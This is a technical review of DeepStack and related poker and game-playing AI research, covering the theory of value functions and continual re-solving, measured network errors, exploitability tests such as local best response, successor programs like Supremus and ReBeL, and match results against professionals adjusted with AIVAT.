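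Two players each choose heads or tails at the same time. The first player wins a point if the choices match, plus a tiny bonus if both are heads, and loses a point if they differ. The first player can then either do nothing or give the other player 1,000 points. The first player should do nothing, and should choose heads about half the time.

Now suppose a value function is computed as if the first player would give away the 1,000 points after any choice that the current strategy never makes. These are still equilibrium values, because a mistake in a situation that never arises doesn't change the player's expected score. CFR begins with both choices equally likely. The bonus then moves the first player to heads, and the second player responds with tails. The first player now loses a point every time and should switch to tails, but the value function gives switching a value of −999. CFR therefore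 settles on heads, which loses every time.

Kovařík and colleagues distinguish three grades of value function, according to where the values must reflect a player's best play.

| Grade | Situations where the values must be right | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable | those that occur under both players' current strategies | finding the value of the whole position |
| Counterfactual | also those a player could reach by changing only their own strategy | CFR and best responses |
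| Universal | all situations, including those that both players would have to change strategy to reach | ordinary chess-style search in games without hidden information |

Depth-limited CFR provably approaches an equilibrium when it uses counterfactual-grade values, which are accurate even for hands that a player currently folds. Reachable-grade values, which are accurate only for hands the player currently keeps playing, are provably not enough in general. DeepStack's network therefore has to value the folded hands too.

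If "equilibrium" has its usual meaning in Moravčík and colleagues' proof, the misleading values in this example would count as free of error under the theorem. Kovařík and colleagues show that replacing a player's strategy for the unreached hands with a best response is enough to close this gap, and Brown and colleagues' definition of a hand's value already includes this step. DeepStack's training examples should also avoid the problem, because the random ranges give every hand some probability and the solver was a version of CFR.

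Kovařík and colleagues also examined how much information about the players' earlier strategies a value function needs. Both players' ranges at the current public state are enough, regardless of what would have happened at other public states. In general, the full ranges are needed. The researchers proved that, in at least some games, ruling out one combination of hidden cards can change the value of any other combination at the same public state, so a value function that left out part of a range could give wrong values.

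Kovařík and colleagues proved that the average of two reachable-grade value functions is always another one, but left open whether the same is true of the counterfactual grade. The question matters because neural networks tend to average the answers in their training examples, though the researchers found no difficulties with this in practice.

### Public belief states outside poker

Poker players see every bet and every public card, so it is easy to tell what both of them know. Šustr and colleagues needed a definition of a public state that also works when players don't see all of each other's moves. Under their strictest version, two courses of play belong to the same public state if either player can't tell them apart, or if a chain of such pairs connects them. If one player can't tell A from B, and the other can't tell B from C, then all three belong together. This holds even if both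 players can tell A from C, because it isn't common knowledge that they can.

Public states of this kind can contain positions after different numbers of moves, and a player may have to act several times within one. This happens in some versions of blind chess, where a player learns that it is their turn but not how many illegal moves the opponent has just tried. Šustr and colleagues' version of continual re-solving therefore keeps its strategy until play enters a public state that the strategy doesn't cover. They proved that re-solving adds no exploitability if the old strategy, the limits and the new solution are all exact. For a version that samples lines of play instead of following them all, they proved that exploitability shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$.

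The method saves less work when the players have less knowledge in common. Under Šustr and colleagues' general definition, a single public state can even cover the whole game, and re-solving then means solving the game from the beginning. Brown and colleagues give reconnaissance chess, where players see only small parts of the board, as an example of a game with too little common knowledge for their approach. The value function would need a probability for every sequence of observations a player might have had, and there are far too many sequences for this to be practical.

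Garrido-Merchán sets out when a game with hidden information can become an ordinary decision problem over public belief states. The game must have two players with opposite interests, the observations must be public, and the rules and both strategies must be common knowledge. The result is the game with the imaginary referee, in which players announce their action probabilities for every possible hand.

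Garrido-Merchán remarks informally that the new game has the same value as the original and that its equilibria give equilibria of the original. The first claim is right, but the rock-paper-scissors variant is a counterexample to the second. In the new game, the first player announces a mixture of 40% rock, 40% paper and 20% scissors. Every reply is equally good, so the second player can always answer that announcement with paper. The first player can't gain by announcing more scissors, because the second player would hear the change and switch to rock. This is an equilibrium of the new game. In the original game, the second player hears nothing, so the first player can switch to scissors and win two points every time.

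The new game thus leaves out secret changes of strategy, so a program needs extra protection against them. DeepStack gets this protection from the limits it sets, and Brown and colleagues' method gets it by choosing an iteration at random.

The same construction is better justified when the players are a team. Garrido-Merchán describes an imaginary coordinator who sees only what everyone knows and gives each player a rule for turning private information into actions. Teammates can agree on these rules in advance, so their strategies can be common knowledge, whereas opponents at a poker table have no such agreement.

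### Where DeepStack departs from the proof

The most important departure is the short list of bet sizes, and Moravčík and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't hold because of it. When the lookahead leaves out the opponent's best bet, neither more iterations nor a better network will correct the limits. The proof also doesn't cover two other shortcuts. DeepStack sometimes forces the simulated opponent to play on with an estimated range, and when it calculates on the turn, it groups similar hands for all river actions.

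DeepStack uses self-play values, its simulated opponent's average winnings, as limits. The proof instead requires best-response values, the most that each hand could win against DeepStack's new strategy.

The one-bet game shows how the lower self-play values can offset the error from an inexact calculation. Suppose DeepStack's last calculation stopped slightly too early and would call 48% of the time instead of 50%. A bluff then wins 0.04 on average, and the best-response values are 1.48 for the strong hand and 0.04 for the weak one. If these values are the limits, only a 48% calling rate satisfies both, so the next calculation would repeat the mistake. If the simulated bettor bluffed with 3/14 of the weak hands, the self-play value of the weak hand would be only 0.009. No calling rate would then satisfy both limits, and the auxiliary game would settle on about 49.6%, closer to the correct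 50%.

In other cases, limits that are too low could push DeepStack towards a worse strategy. Besides their tests on smaller games, Moravčík and colleagues measured DeepStack's exploitability in one situation on the river. With self-play values, exploitability fell to a low level as the number of iterations increased, much as it did with best-response values.

The theorem gives no useful figure even for a program that meets every condition. Moravčík and colleagues give formulas for the constants but don't work them out for hold'em. For one lookahead, $k$ is the payoff range (highest minus lowest) multiplied by the number of decision points and the square root of the number of actions. A player can win or lose at most 200 big blinds, so the range is 400. With ten million decision points, four actions and 1,000 iterations, the term $k/\sqrt{T}$ comes to about 250 million big blinds per game,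 far more than a player can lose. CFR usually does far better than its worst-case bound, but only experiments can show how much better.

The theorem is also limited to two-player zero-sum games. In such games, a player can combine strategies from different equilibria without losing anything, so DeepStack doesn't need to identify which equilibrium its opponent favors. This fails in Garrido-Merchán's example, where two partners score a point if they send the same symbol, 0 or 1. Both always sending 0 and both always sending 1 are equally good equilibria, but a player who always sends 0 would never score with one who always sends 1. With more than two players, or with partly shared interests, a program has to predict what the others will do.

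Exploitability measures the worst case, so it also covers any attempt to mislead DeepStack. If a program's exploitability is 10 mbb/g, an opponent who uses false patterns or misleading bets can win at most 10 mbb/g more than the value of the game. The theorem gives no similar guarantee about what DeepStack could gain by misleading an opponent, because the proof does not use the opponent's actual beliefs.

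## Computer experiments: accuracy of the values and weakness of the play

The theorem bounds DeepStack's exploitability based on the error in its values, but the bound is far too loose to describe a real program. Researchers have therefore measured both directly, by comparing the networks' values with calculated ones and by building opponents to look for weaknesses in the resulting play.

### The network's errors

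Moravčík and colleagues tested each network on situations kept out of its training. They report an average error of 0.026 of the pot for the turn network and 0.034 for the flop network.

| Network | Error on training situations | Error on new situations |
|---|---|---|
| Turn | 0.016 | 0.026 |
| Flop | 0.008 | 0.034 |
| Before the flop | 0.000053 | 0.000055 |

The flop network's error was four times as large on new situations as on the ones it was trained on, which suggests that it had partly memorized its one million examples. The gap was smaller for the turn network, which had ten million. The auxiliary network had the easiest task, with only 169 kinds of hand and no public cards.

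The figure of 0.026 is an average Huber loss, so it does not mean that the network typically missed by under 3% of the pot. In its standard form, the Huber loss for an error of $x$ pots is $x^2/2$ when $x$ is below 1, so an error of 0.2 pots gives a loss of 0.02. If DeepStack's developers used this form, a loss of 0.026 means a root-mean-square error of at least 0.23 pots. Part of this may not be real error, since the network may be giving the values of a different equilibrium from the one in the test data.

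A network with a low average loss can also make large errors in rare situations. Suppose a network were exactly right in 99 situations out of 100, and wrong by a whole pot for every hand in the remaining one. Its average loss would be 0.005, less than a fifth of the turn network's. But DeepStack could play very badly whenever the remaining situation came up, and CFR might even make that situation more likely, because if the network overvalues a player's hands at some unusual pair of ranges, CFR will favour actions that lead there. The theorem requires the error to be small wherever the lookahead uses the network, and a low average over random situations doesn't establish that.

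Using more than five layers hardly reduced the turn network's error on new situations. But Moravčík and colleagues trained every version on the same ten million situations, and they thought larger networks might do better with more examples.

The values the network learns from are also inexact, because the solver allowed only a few bet sizes. Moravčík and colleagues measured the effect on 100 random river situations. Their reference values came from 4,000 iterations of CFR with nine bet sizes. They then ran 1,000 iterations with fewer bet sizes and added up the errors over all hands.

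| Bets allowed | Size of the game tree | Total error (mbb/g) |
|---|---|---|
| All nine sizes | 555,000 | 18.1 |
| Half pot, pot, twice pot, all-in | 360,000 | 21.0 |
| Pot, all-in | 61,000 | 25.5 |
| Half pot, pot, all-in | 126,000 | 41.4 |
| Half pot, all-in | 100,000 | 58.2 |
| Twice pot, all-in | 48,000 | 64.8 |

Allowing only pot-sized and all-in bets, as DeepStack's developers did when computing the training values, gives values close to those from the full set of bets, with a tree one ninth the size. Adding a half-pot bet makes the values less accurate.

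### What the buckets cost

Hopner and Loza Mencía measured how much accuracy DeepStack's buckets lose. They solved 300,000 situations on the turn, trained networks on 80% of them and tested the networks on the rest. They compared four ways of presenting the hands:

- **Strength buckets** group hands by the average of their squared chance of winning, which favours hands that will be very strong after some river cards.
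- **Board buckets** first sort the public cards into ten types, according to how high they are and how many straights and flushes they allow, and then divide the hands for each type by strength.
- **Histogram buckets** are the kind that DeepStack uses.
- **Separate hands** means no buckets, with one probability for each of the 1,326 hands.

The next table gives the average Huber loss for each. The first column of figures is the loss from replacing each hand's correct value with its bucket's average, without any network.

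| Method | Loss from grouping alone | Network's loss on bucket values | Network's loss on hand values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength buckets | 0.0240 | 0.0330 | 0.0434 |
| Board buckets | 0.0406 | 0.0161 | 0.0478 |
| Histogram buckets | 0.0258 | 0.0102 | 0.0297 |
| Separate hands | 0 | 0.0143 | 0.0143 |

With DeepStack's kind of buckets, grouping hands accounts for a loss of 0.0258 on its own, and the trained network's loss on hand values is only slightly higher at 0.0297. A better network with the same buckets could therefore have removed very little of the error, but using separate hands instead of buckets halved it.

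On bucket values, the histogram network looks more accurate than the one with separate hands, but it is half as accurate on individual hands. If DeepStack's published errors are for bucket values, its errors for individual hands were larger.

Hopner and Loza Mencía did not put their networks into a poker program, so they could not tell whether halving the error would make the play stronger. Two hands in the same bucket may have wrong values without the program choosing a worse action.

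### From wrong values to weak play

To find out how errors in the values affect play, Kovařík and colleagues used three games small enough for a computer to calculate exploitability exactly. The first was Leduc hold'em, the poker game with six cards. In the second, goofspiel, each player has five cards and secretly bids one each round, then learns only who won the round. In the third, oshi-zumo, the players secretly bid coins to push a token towards each other's end of a short board.

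The researchers split each game into an early and a late part. They gave both players random strategies for the early part, solved the late part with 1,000 iterations of CFR+, and trained a network on the resulting values. They saved a copy of the network after each pass through the training data. They used each copy to supply the values for a depth-limited version of CFR+, and calculated how exploitable the resulting strategy for the early part was.

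As a check, the researchers tried a function that returned the same value for everything. This gave an exploitability of 0.7 in oshi-zumo, 0.5 in goofspiel and 0.2 in Leduc hold'em. With well-trained networks, exploitability fell below 0.01 in all three games, about as low as running CFR+ on the whole game. Exploitability and network error fell together during training, and it made little difference whether they measured the error by the Huber loss, the average miss or the largest miss. Exploitability was low well before the error stopped improving.

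This is the best evidence that more accurate values lead to sounder play, but it doesn't give a way to convert DeepStack's Huber loss of 0.026 into an exploitability. The best networks in the small games had a loss below 0.001, and their values were on a different scale.

Kovařík and colleagues also tested how accurate the networks were in situations unlike their training data, by leaving out one public state at a time, training on the others and testing on the missing one. The largest error was 0.08 in Leduc hold'em, which has 87 public states at the point where the network takes over, and 0.1 in oshi-zumo, which has 17. In goofspiel, which has only nine, it reached 2.6. A network can therefore be accurate in a situation missing from its training data if the data include enough similar situations, but it can be badly wrong if they don't.

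The networks were about as accurate on the ranges that CFR produced while solving the games as on the random ranges in the training data, even though the two kinds looked very different. This supports DeepStack's use of random ranges, although a public state in Leduc hold'em allows only three different hands per player, compared with more than a thousand in Texas hold'em.

### Local best response

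Hold'em is too large for anyone to calculate a worst-case opponent, so Viliam Lisý and Michael Bowling designed local best response, an attack that needs less computation and has full access to a program's action probabilities. At each decision, the attack uses these probabilities and Bayes' rule to work out the program's exact range. It then estimates how much each of its own actions would win if nobody bet again for the rest of the game, and takes the action with the highest estimate.

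The players take turns as dealer, so neither has an advantage over a whole match, and an equilibrium strategy loses nothing on average. The amount that local best response wins is therefore a lower limit on the program's exploitability, and a worst-case opponent could win far more.

Moravčík and colleagues ran the attack with four sets of actions. The table gives the attack's average winnings in mbb/g, so a negative figure means the program won.

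| Program | Only folds and calls | Pot-sized and all-in bets on the turn and river | 56 bet sizes on the turn and river | 56 bet sizes on the flop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean (2014) | 721 | 3,852 | 4,675 | 983 |
| Slumbot (2016) | 522 | 4,020 | 3,763 | 1,227 |
| Act1 (2016) | 407 | 2,597 | 3,302 | 847 |
| Full Cards | −424 | −536 | 2,403 | 1,008 |
| DeepStack | −428 | −383 | −775 | −602 |

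The first three programs are of the older, coarser kind. In all four settings, the attack beat them and lost to DeepStack. The setting in the last column focuses on the flop, where DeepStack relies most on its networks. When Moravčík and colleagues changed the list of bets that DeepStack considers for its next action, the attack still lost by about 400 mbb/g or more.

Full Cards helps to explain the difference. Moravčík and colleagues built it to tell every hand apart, but it includes only pot-sized and all-in bets and rounds any other bet to one of these. Solving it took 14 years of processor time, even with stacks half the usual size. The attack lost to Full Cards when limited to those two bets, but won 2,403 mbb/g when it used other sizes. Much of the weakness of such programs therefore comes from rounding bets, which DeepStack doesn't do.

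Local best response can also miss very large weaknesses because it ignores later bets when it chooses an action. In the two-round version of the one-bet game, for example, an opponent might always call the first bet and always fold to the second. A bettor who knows this can bet twice with any hand and win 2 every time. Local best response leaves out the second bet, so it calculates that a bluff with the weak hand loses 1. It therefore checks that hand and bets only the strong one. If the bettor is strong 30% of the time, this attack wins an average of 0.6. That is less than the game's value of 0.675, so the test would show no weakness in an opponent who could lose 1.325 more than that value.

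For the same reason, giving the attack more actions can make it less effective, because it may take a small profit early and miss a larger one later. It often did best when it only called in the first two rounds and let the pot grow.

Local best response is especially unsuited to finding ways to mislead DeepStack. An opponent might call on the flop with hands they would normally raise, to distort DeepStack's estimate of their range. They would give up value on the flop and could profit only on the turn. Local best response would not do this deliberately, because it never gives up value now to gain more later.

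### A rebuilt DeepStack

DeepStack's developers didn't publish a match against another strong program. Zarick and colleagues rebuilt DeepStack from its published description and played it against Slumbot, which won the 2018 Annual Computer Poker Competition. Slumbot looks up every action in a strategy computed in advance, rather than searching during a game.

The copy was close to the original but not identical. Its developers lacked the details of how DeepStack grouped hands on the river, so on the turn their version stopped at the river card and used a network instead. When they compared which hands each program folds when it acts first, the two mostly agreed, but the copy folded a ten and a two of different suits 62% of the time, while the original always played them. The copy's networks were more accurate than the original's, with errors of 0.016 on the turn and 0.028 on the flop.

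Over 150,000 games, the rebuilt DeepStack lost to Slumbot by 63 mbb/g, with a standard error of 40. Two equally strong programs would produce a gap at least this large about one time in nine. The result is therefore only weak evidence that Slumbot was better, but much stronger evidence that this version of DeepStack was not much stronger than Slumbot.

The loss is surprising but doesn't contradict the results of local best response, which won 4,020 mbb/g from an earlier version of Slumbot and nothing from DeepStack. A program can have enormous weaknesses that a particular opponent doesn't exploit, and DeepStack doesn't search for them. In a similar example from Moravčík and colleagues, Slumbot and Act1 were within 20 mbb/g of each other in direct play, although local best response won up to 4,020 mbb/g from Slumbot and at most 3,302 from Act1.

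If the rebuilt program really loses 63 mbb/g to Slumbot, its exploitability is at least that high, because a worst-case opponent would win at least as much as Slumbot does. A match against an ordinary program may therefore have exposed a weakness that local best response missed.

Zarick and colleagues then built an improved program, Supremus, which beat Slumbot by 176 mbb/g over another 150,000 games, with a standard error of 44. This is 239 mbb/g better than the rebuilt DeepStack, a difference of about four standard errors. Its developers kept DeepStack's network architecture, kind of buckets and random ranges, but changed four other things:

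- **The solver.** Supremus leaves the first 100 iterations of CFR out of its average strategy and gives later iterations steadily more weight. It also updates both players' strategies at the same time. Updating them in turn is usually faster, but Zarick and colleagues found the reverse when a network supplies the values.
- **The speed.** The whole calculation runs on a graphics processor, without moving data in and out of its memory. On the flop, 1,000 iterations take 0.8 seconds, less than a sixth of the time that DeepStack needs for the same tree.
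- **The networks.** Supremus has the additional river network, larger training sets and longer solver runs described earlier.
- **The bets.** For its own next action, Supremus considers seven sizes, from a third of the pot to all-in. DeepStack considers three or four.

The changes to the training reduced the networks' errors considerably:

| Network | DeepStack | Rebuilt DeepStack | Supremus |
|---|---|---|---|
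| Turn | 0.026 | 0.016 | 0.010 |
| Flop | 0.034 | 0.028 | 0.011 |

The original DeepStack therefore seems to have fallen short of what its design could do. Its developers had limited time and hardware, and its flop network in particular had too few examples. Supremus also learned values from random ranges and won easily, so that method was not what held DeepStack back. However, Zarick and colleagues played only the complete program against Slumbot, so it isn't clear how much of the 239 mbb/g came from better values and how much from faster calculation or more bet sizes.

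Zarick and colleagues also report that Supremus did better against local best response. When the attack could only fold or call, the original DeepStack won 428 mbb/g from it, the rebuilt version 536 and Supremus 951. They interpret this as lower exploitability, but the figures don't support that. A losing attack shows only that exploitability is at least zero, however much the attack loses. Supremus won more from a clumsy opponent, but a different opponent might still find a serious weakness in it.

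### Learning from beliefs that arise in play

A program can also train on the public belief states it reaches when it plays against itself, instead of on random ranges. ReBeL, by Brown and colleagues, starts at the beginning of the game with an untrained network. It solves a lookahead a few actions deep with CFR, taking the values at the edge from the current network. The solution gives a value for every hand at the start of the lookahead, and these values become a training example. ReBeL then moves to a public belief state at the edge of the lookahead, solves another lookahead from there, and continues until the game ends.

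At first, the examples are accurate only near the end of the game, where the lookahead reaches the actual payoffs. As the network learns these values, lookaheads from slightly earlier in the game can use them, and accuracy spreads back towards the start.

During training, as in actual play, ReBeL takes each new public belief state from a randomly chosen iteration of CFR, so the network also learns values for the ranges that poor early strategies produce. One of the two players also occasionally makes a random move, so that training reaches situations that good play would avoid.

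Brown and colleagues compared a network trained on beliefs from self-play with one trained on random beliefs. They used a shortened form of hold'em, in which both players automatically check or call until the turn, and calculated exploitability for one set of four public cards. With the self-play network, ReBeL did about as well as 125 iterations of CFR on the full game. Leading poker programs typically use between 100 and 1,000 iterations. Brown and colleagues wrote that the network trained on random beliefs "fails to learn anything valuable".

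This result seems to conflict with Supremus and with the experiments in small games, where random ranges were good enough. The number of possible hands probably explains part of the difference, since a few thousand random strategies can cover the possible ranges over three hands much better than over a thousand. DeepStack and Supremus also used buckets and a procedure designed to produce varied ranges. The result is therefore good evidence that random beliefs can fail without such help, but little evidence about whether DeepStack's own network learned well.

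In full hold'em, ReBeL beat Slumbot by 45 mbb/g (standard error 5) and BabyTartanian8, another former competition winner, by 9 mbb/g (standard error 4). It also won 881 mbb/g from local best response. Over 7,500 games, it beat Dong Kim, a leading specialist in two-player poker, by 165 mbb/g (standard error 69).

Supremus won more from Slumbot than ReBeL did, 176 mbb/g against 45. Supremus's figure is much less certain, and the two teams may not have played under identical conditions, but the comparison is not evidence that self-play beliefs are necessary for strong poker. Their main advantage is that they require less expert knowledge. ReBeL's developers did not have to design a distribution of situations, and the same method worked for Liar's Dice, a game of bidding on hidden dice. In four small versions of that game, ReBeL's strategies were at most 17 times as exploitable as those from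 running CFR on the whole game for the same number of iterations, and both were close to equilibrium. The disadvantage is that playing all those games takes a lot of computation. Brown and colleagues used up to 128 machines with eight graphics processors each.

Student of Games, by Schmid and colleagues, extends self-play training to games with and without hidden information. Several of its developers also worked on DeepStack. It keeps DeepStack's method of re-solving with limits on the opponent's values, but it trains through self-play instead of on random situations and uses a single network instead of separate ones for each round.

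The network learns from the results of games that the program plays against itself and from public belief states where an earlier search used the network to estimate values. The program solves some of these states again, each with its own search, and the network learns from the more accurate values. This focuses training on the beliefs that the search has to evaluate, including ones that never occur in a finished game.

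Student of Games also builds its lookahead differently from DeepStack, which includes every listed action up to a fixed depth. That would be impractical in Go. Student of Games instead starts with a small tree and alternates between running CFR and adding the continuations that seem most relevant.

Schmid and colleagues report that Student of Games plays chess and Go strongly and beat the strongest openly available program for two-player no-limit hold'em. It also beat the best previous program for Scotland Yard, a board game where detectives chase a player whose location is usually hidden. These results show that belief-conditioned values are useful well beyond poker. But Student of Games differs from DeepStack in its search, network and training, so we can't tell from its wins how much the change in beliefs contributed.

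### Pokémon

*PokaiTrainer* (Yu, 2026) applied a similar design to the official doubles format of competitive Pokémon. Each player brings a team of six creatures, secretly chooses four for the battle, and starts with two on the field. Each turn, both players choose their moves at the same time from around a hundred options each, and a single pair of choices can have hundreds of random outcomes.

The main hidden information is which four creatures the opponent chose. There are 15 possibilities before the battle and at most six once the first two creatures appear. PokaiTrainer keeps a probability for each possibility, and its network returns a value for each. Yu's format reveals nearly everything else about the teams, except some numbers that determine how fast and tough each creature is. The program estimates these from the order of moves and the damage it observes.

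PokaiTrainer won 59% of 150 best-of-three matches on a public website against human players with an average rating of about 1,320. Its rating settled between 1,350 and 1,400 and briefly reached 1,492, which put it among the top 500 players. Nearly all of its strength comes from the search. When Yu let the trained networks choose moves without searching, a simple search that only counted material beat them in 71% of games.

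Yu also found that two programs can look equally strong in a match but differ greatly in how much a well-informed opponent could win from them. Yu made a version of PokaiTrainer that used the same network but replaced CFR with a common search method that doesn't aim for an equilibrium. The two versions were almost exactly even over 2,048 games. Yu then tested each version against a form of local best response that knew the program's move probabilities and its hidden choices. This attack won 83.6% of games against the version without CFR and 49.6% against the version with it.

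The 49.6% figure applies only when PokaiTrainer picked its moves at random with exactly the probabilities that CFR recommended. When it always made the move with the highest probability, the attack won 77.7%. The attack also relied on PokaiTrainer's own estimates of what each move was worth, so it couldn't exploit mistakes in them.

Yu's tests suggest that the value network misjudged many positions. They included 123 pairs of positions that differ in a single fact, such as which creature moves first. In each pair, an exact calculation showed that one position was a certain win, worth 1, and the other a certain loss, worth −1, so the network's values should have differed by about 2. In versions from the middle of training, the average difference was only 0.16 to 0.23, and at most three pairs differed by 0.7 or more. At one stage, the network gave certain losses an average value of 0.75.

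The search often compensated for these errors near the end of a battle, where it could reach the outcome. In 33 late positions, its values fell within the correct limits even with the least accurate network, although 79% of that network's estimates fell outside them. Early in a battle, the search has to rely on the network, whose estimates there remained too high even after more training.

Yu attributes the errors in positions that are sure to lose partly to self-play, which rarely reaches such lopsided positions. To compensate, Yu had the program stop some games halfway, change a few facts about the position and play on from there. Training on self-play therefore has the opposite weakness to training on random situations. It concentrates on beliefs and positions that matter in ordinary games, so the program's values may be much less reliable when an opponent leads it into an unusual position.

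PokaiTrainer also leaves out half of the beliefs that DeepStack's network uses. It keeps probabilities for the opponent's hidden choices, but assumes that the opponent already knows PokaiTrainer's. Yu points out that this assumption is cautious and prevents the program from exploiting anything the opponent doesn't know. If an opponent wrongly expects a certain creature to come off the bench, PokaiTrainer calculates the same values as if the opponent had seen the whole team, so its search places no value on keeping the opponent uncertain.

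## Matches against people and programs

Local best response attacks a program using the program's own action probabilities. Moravčík and colleagues also tested DeepStack against people, who couldn't see those probabilities and could learn its strategy only by playing it. In late 2016, DeepStack played 44,852 games against 33 professionals from 17 countries and won an average of 492 mbb/g, compared with the roughly 50 mbb/g that professionals aim for.

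### The 2016 study

The International Federation of Poker helped find players through its national member organizations, and the researchers chose only people who had registered as professional poker players. Each player had four weeks to complete 3,000 games online and could play up to four games at once. The top three finishers won 5,000, 2,500 and 1,250 Canadian dollars.

Eleven players completed the 3,000 games, one after the deadline. The table gives DeepStack's winnings against each player in mbb/g, with 95% confidence intervals. The last column shows winnings corrected for luck by a method explained below.

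| Player | DeepStack's winnings in chips | DeepStack's winnings, adjusted for luck |
|---|---|---|
| Martin Sturc | −515 ± 575 | 70 ± 119 |
| Stanislav Voloshin | −65 ± 648 | 126 ± 103 |
| Prakshat Shrimankar | 174 ± 667 | 139 ± 97 |
| Ivan Shabalin | 153 ± 633 | 170 ± 99 |
| Lucas Schaumann | 160 ± 576 | 207 ± 87 |
| Phil Laak | 774 ± 677 | 212 ± 143 |
| Kaishi Sun | 5 ± 729 | 363 ± 116 |
| Dmitry Lesnoy | −87 ± 753 | 411 ± 138 |
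| Antonio Parlavecchio | 1,096 ± 962 | 618 ± 212 |
| Pol Dmit | 883 ± 793 | 1,008 ± 156 |
| Muskan Sethi | 2,144 ± 1,019 | 1,009 ± 184 |

Three of the eleven players finished ahead of DeepStack in chips, and DeepStack's lead in chips was statistically significant against only four. After an adjustment that removed an estimate of the luck, DeepStack was ahead of all eleven, and significantly ahead of ten. Its lead was not significant against Martin Sturc, who won 515 mbb/g in chips but was 70 mbb/g behind after the adjustment.

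Over all 44,852 games, the adjustment hardly changed DeepStack's average, from 492 to 486 mbb/g, but it narrowed the confidence interval from ±220 to ±40. That average includes 22 players who stopped early. They lost about 740 mbb/g on average after adjustment, weighted by the number of games each played, which is almost as much as they would have lost by folding every hand. The eleven finishers lost an average of 394 mbb/g, which is probably a better guide to DeepStack's performance against people who were trying hard. Players who were losing badly may have been more likely to give up, since they had little chance of a prize if they continued.

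### How AIVAT removes luck

The adjustment method is called AIVAT, short for action-informed value assessment tool. It needs the exact strategy of at least one player and some estimate of what each situation is worth (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2018). DeepStack supplied both, since it calculates action probabilities for every hand it could hold and its networks estimate the values.

In the one-bet game, suppose the bettor has the strong hand with probability 0.3 and bluffs with 3/14 of the weak hands. An evaluator who knows this strategy, but not how often the opponent calls, wants to measure the bettor's average winnings. The true average is 0.45, but the result of a single game can range from −1 to 2.

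AIVAT first averages over the hands the bettor could have held. After a bet, the bettor has the strong hand two thirds of the time. The opponent can't see the card, so they would have responded in the same way to either hand. If the opponent calls, AIVAT replaces the actual result with

$$\tfrac{2}{3} \times 2 + \tfrac{1}{3} \times (-1) = 1.$$

If the opponent folds, the bettor wins 1 with either hand. After a check, the bettor always has the weak hand and wins 0.

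The remaining luck is whether the bettor happened to bet. A bet is worth 1 and happens 45% of the time, and a check is worth 0, so the average value before the choice is 0.45. AIVAT adds this average and subtracts the value of the action the bettor took. The correction is 0.45 − 1 = −0.55 after a bet and 0.45 − 0 = 0.45 after a check.

| What happens | Actual winnings | Averaged over the bettor's hands | Correction | Adjusted result |
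|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong hand bets, opponent folds | 1 | 1 | −0.55 | 0.45 |
| Strong hand bets, opponent calls | 2 | 1 | −0.55 | 0.45 |
| Weak hand bets, opponent folds | 1 | 1 | −0.55 | 0.45 |
| Weak hand bets, opponent calls | −1 | 1 | −0.55 | 0.45 |
| Weak hand checks | 0 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

In this example, one game gives the exact average. In hold'em, AIVAT also corrects for the luck of the public cards and the opponent's private cards. It compares the estimated value after each deal with the average estimate over all the cards that could have been dealt. Some luck always remains, because the value estimates are imperfect and the evaluator doesn't know the opponent's strategy.

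It may seem circular to judge DeepStack's results with DeepStack's own value estimates. But errors in the estimates make the adjusted results vary more without changing their average. Suppose the evaluator wrongly values a bet at 2 instead of 1. The average before the choice becomes 0.9, and the corrections become −1.1 and 0.9. The adjusted result is now −0.1 after a bet and 0.9 after a check, which still averages to the right answer:

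$$0.45 \times (-0.1) + 0.55 \times 0.9 = 0.45.$$

Burch and colleagues prove that the corrections average to zero under any fixed set of values, as long as the evaluator has the right probabilities for the cards and for the known player's actions. DeepStack therefore couldn't have improved its expected score by overrating its own hands.

The values have to be fixed in advance. *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* (Kim and Sandholm, 2026) shows why with 10,000 published games between professionals and Pluribus, a program for six-player poker. Kim and Sandholm looked at the results first, then chose the values that made the adjusted results vary as little as possible. All 14 players then appeared to win more than 2,000 mbb/g, which is impossible in a game where one player's gain is another's loss. With other values, they could make Pluribus look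 like an almost certain winner or an almost certain loser in the same games. DeepStack's networks finished training before the matches, so its results don't have this problem.

With DeepStack's values, AIVAT cut the standard deviation of the results by 85%. A match then needs about 44 times fewer games to reach the same precision, because the number of games needed grows with the square of the standard deviation. In earlier tests on matches between programs, Burch and colleagues used values from a very coarse version of the game and got a 68% reduction. They take the difference as a sign that DeepStack's values were better. The comparison is rough because the two tests had different players, but it suggests that DeepStack's estimates tracked what happened in games against people.

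DeepStack also played 28 matches in which the players kept their chips from one game to the next until one of them had none left. It won 14 and lost 14. Burch and colleagues used each player's share of the chips as an estimate of their chance of winning. With AIVAT, they estimated that DeepStack had a 59% chance of winning a match, plus or minus two percentage points.

Adjusting for luck doesn't make it safe to stop a match whenever the result looks good. In *AV-AIVAT*, Li, Chen and Huang (2026) simulated a leaderboard where the players were equally strong and an evaluator stopped at the first favourable result. In 61% of cases, the evaluator found an advantage that didn't exist. DeepStack's matches were set in advance at 3,000 games, but the 22 players who didn't finish stopped when they liked, which is another reason to give more weight to those who finished.

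### Were the opponents good enough?

Brown, Sandholm and Amos object that DeepStack beat only "non-elite" professionals, and that nobody had shown it could beat the best earlier programs. Many professionals specialize in games with more players or smaller stacks, and can make a living at those without being among the best at two-player no-limit hold'em. The size of some of the losses supports the objection, since a specialist would be unlikely to lose 1,000 mbb/g over 3,000 games.

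Sandholm made the same point about the players in early 2017. According to New Equipment Digest's *AI Dominance No Bluff; Beats World's Best Poker Players*, Michael Bowling, who led the DeepStack project, accepted that Sandholm's program had faced better players but questioned whether those players were at their best.

That program was Libratus, which Sandholm and Noam Brown built at Carnegie Mellon University. In January 2017, it played 120,000 games over 20 days against four leading specialists: Dong Kim, Daniel McAulay, Jimmy Chou and Jason Les. The players shared $200,000 according to their results. They worked in two pairs, and each deal went to both pairs with the sides reversed, which partly cancelled out the luck of the cards. The university's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros* reports that Libratus won 1,766,250 chips in total. This is 147 mbb/g, with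 a 95% interval of ±77. Kim lost 85,649 chips and Les lost 880,087, so the margin depended heavily on the opponent, even among specialists.

For the first half of each game, Libratus followed a strategy its developers had computed in advance. After that, it re-solved the rest of the game whenever the opponent acted, much as DeepStack does. These calculations ran to the end of the game, so Libratus didn't need a network to estimate values under different ranges. The preparation took millions of hours of processor time.

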